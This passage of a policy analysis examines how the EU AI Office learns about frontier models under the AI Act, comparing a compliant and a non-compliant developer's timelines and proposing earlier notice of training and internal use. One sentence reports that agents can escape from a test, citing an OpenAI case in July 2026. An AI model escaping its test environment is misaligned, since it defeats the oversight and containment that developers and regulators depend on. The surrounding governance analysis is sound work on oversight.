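Developers sometimes exclude the EU only partly. Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 under terms that withhold the licence from people and companies based in the EU but allow people there to use products built on the model. Those terms probably don't count as a clear exclusion in the Commission's sense.

An earlier launch outside the EU can still help the Office. If a company releases a model in the United States on 1 June and in the EU on 1 September, outsiders have three months to test it before the Model Report is due. The Office may then know more about the model's abilities before its EU release than it would if the model had launched everywhere on the same day.

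### From plan to release, with a company that complies

Suppose a company plans to train a model for the EU market using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the notification threshold. It finishes its compute estimate on 4 January 2027, trains the model from 1 February to 31 May, uses it internally from June to August, and releases it on 1 September. Training would require about 12,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, running at 40% of their peak speed.

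Training takes 120 days. At a steady pace, the total passes 10^25 FLOP after a fifth of that time:

120 × (1 × 10^25) / (5 × 10^25) = 24 days

That is 24 February. The company has signed the safety chapter of the Code, writes a new Framework, and meets every deadline on the last possible day. The third column of the table assumes the Commission's reading of the Act is correct.

| Date in 2027 | What the Office holds | What it could demand | What only the company knows |
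|---|---|---|---|
| 18 January, notification due | The compute estimate and the method behind it | The testing plan and the planned release date | The model's design and training data |
| 22 February, Framework due | The company's risk tiers and its forecast of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | An explanation of how the tiers apply to this model | Results of early experiments |
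| 24 February, compute passes 10^25 FLOP | Nothing new | The risk assessment so far | Results of tests during training |
| 31 May, training ends | Nothing new | Test results and access to the model | What the model can do |
| June to August, internal use | Nothing new, unless a serious incident occurs | Usage logs and access to the version that staff use | What staff use the model for, and any near misses |
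| 1 September, release | The Model Report, or an interim report if the company uses the permitted delay | Further test samples and access to the model | Test runs that it left out of the report |

The Office knows about the model 226 days before release. But after 22 February, it receives no scheduled document about the model for 191 days. During that time, the company finds out what the model can do. Under the Code, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute, but it doesn't have to send the Office the results until the Model Report is due.

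Reports on the company's older models might give the Office some of the missing information, because the six-month development plans in them have to cover the use of other AI models. If the company updates the report on an older model in July, it may have to mention that it is using the new model to improve the older one. The Office would learn that the new model is good enough for such work, but not whether it can break into a bank's network.

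A provider that complies with the Act but hasn't signed the Code sends the notification in January and may send nothing else before release. The Office could demand the same information from it, but would have no Framework to help it decide what to ask first.

### The same model, with a company that doesn't comply

Now suppose the company hasn't signed the Code and doesn't notify the Commission. The Office notices the model when it launches and sends a request for information on 15 September, with a four-week deadline.

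| Date in 2027 | What the Office holds | What it could demand | What only the company knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May, planning and training | Nothing, unless an insider reports the model | The compute estimate and the risk assessment, if it knew whom to ask | That the model exists |
| June to August, internal use | Nothing, unless an insider reports it or a victim traces an attack to the company | Test results, logs and access, if it knew about the model | What the model can do and how staff use it |
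| 1 September, release | Press reports, public test scores and its own estimate of the compute | Documents, test results and access | How the company tested and protected the model |
| 13 October, answers due | The company's answers, if it gives any | Access to check the answers | Anything the Office didn't ask about |

The company has been breaking the law since January, and the Commission can fine it for that. But the Office can't use its powers against a company it has never heard of. If it knows of the company, it can ask whether a new model is in training, and a truthful answer would reveal the failure to notify.

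The two cases differ much more in when the Office learns that the model exists than in when it learns what the model can do. The complying company notifies the Office 226 days before the Office notices the other company's model, but sends its test results between 1 and 22 September, only three to six weeks before the other company's answers are due. Notification gives the Office time to ask questions, but if it asks none, it learns little more before release about the complying company's model than about the other one.

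### What the Office can do with early notice

The Office could ask the complying company for test results on 1 June, when training has just ended. In 2026, the Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests 11 weeks after sending them. At that pace, it would still be analysing the company's answers on 17 August, two weeks before release, and would have no time left to negotiate access and run its own tests.

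If the AI Office asked for the testing plan in January or February instead, it would have about six months to object to a weak one. It could also arrange access in advance so that its own evaluators could start in June.

Even if the Office learns in July that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks, it may be unable to stop the release, because interim measures require evidence of a breach. If the company has notified on time and tested carefully, the Commission would have to show that the company's risk assessment was inadequate, and experts could dispute that for months.

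The Commission could more easily prove a breach by a company that never notified it. But a missing notification doesn't show that the model is dangerous, so the Commission would still need evidence of what the model can do, and it hears of the model only on release day. The AI Office would therefore have a breach to rely on against this company, but would probably find out too late to act before release. It is likely to have that time with a company that has notified the Commission and broken no rules.

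The Commission has even less power over internal use. The only interim measure its implementing regulation names is preventing a company from making a model available on the market. The regulation uses the word "including", which allows for other measures, but a company ordered to stop using a model internally could object that the Act doesn't apply to the model yet. After an evaluation, the Commission could ask for safeguards under Article 93, such as closer monitoring of the company's agents.

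Models can be dangerous before public deployment, as METR's Lawrence Chan argued in January 2025. Thieves can copy a model's weights, and agents can escape from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. A Model Report that arrives on release day meets the Code's deadline but comes too late to prevent these harms.

### Earlier notice and earlier reports

The Commission could start by stating in its guidelines which duties apply during training and internal use. This would require no new law and would make it harder for a company to claim it had misunderstood the rules. But the guidelines aren't binding, and a company might respond by keeping its newest models away from its European staff. The Office would then have gained nothing, and engineers in Dublin or Paris would have worse tools than their colleagues in California.

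A stronger rule could follow California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule. If the EU had a similar rule, with summaries due at the end of each quarter, the AI Office could receive a first summary for the model in the example on 30 June, two months before release.

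A summary leaves out most of the evidence, though, and a quarterly report may not be due until after the model is released. This would happen if the company started using the model internally on 1 July instead, because the next report would be due on 30 September. A duty to notify the Office before internal use begins would avoid this delay.

That duty is hard to apply because someone has to decide when internal use begins. Anthropic deployed several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during the late stages of training, and more and more staff used them, according to the company's system card, which Pistillo quotes. If a company tried a new version every week for three months and had to report each one, the Office would get 13 notices about one model. A single notice would be more practical. It would be due before the company lets the model change the company's software or run experiments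 without a person approving each step, which is roughly when a mistake by the model could do serious damage.

Signatories of the Code could also send a draft Model Report before release. A draft sent on 1 August would give the Office a month with the test results before a September release, instead of none. Some results would change in that time, so the company would have to rewrite parts of the report and the Office would have to reread them. Because its safety staff is small, the Office might need to limit drafts to models that are clearly more capable than the company's previous ones.

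Early reports also carry a security risk. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would want a description of an unreleased model's ability to attack computer systems, and competitors would want to see the company's plans. The Office could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive results on the company's own systems, as it might have to do anyway when it tests a model.

The Commission probably couldn't impose a new reporting duty through its guidelines or a delegated act. Signatories could accept one in a revised Code, but it wouldn't bind companies that haven't signed. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to bind every company, and some companies might then keep more models out of the EU.

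The Commission could test the idea now with its existing powers. Twice a year, it could ask every large developer which models above the threshold it is training or using internally, what they can do, and when it plans to release them. This would add work for the Office, and a company might refuse to answer about a model it doesn't intend to sell. But the Office would learn from a refusal which company to examine more closely, and a dispute over it could lead the EU courts to clarify the Act's scope.
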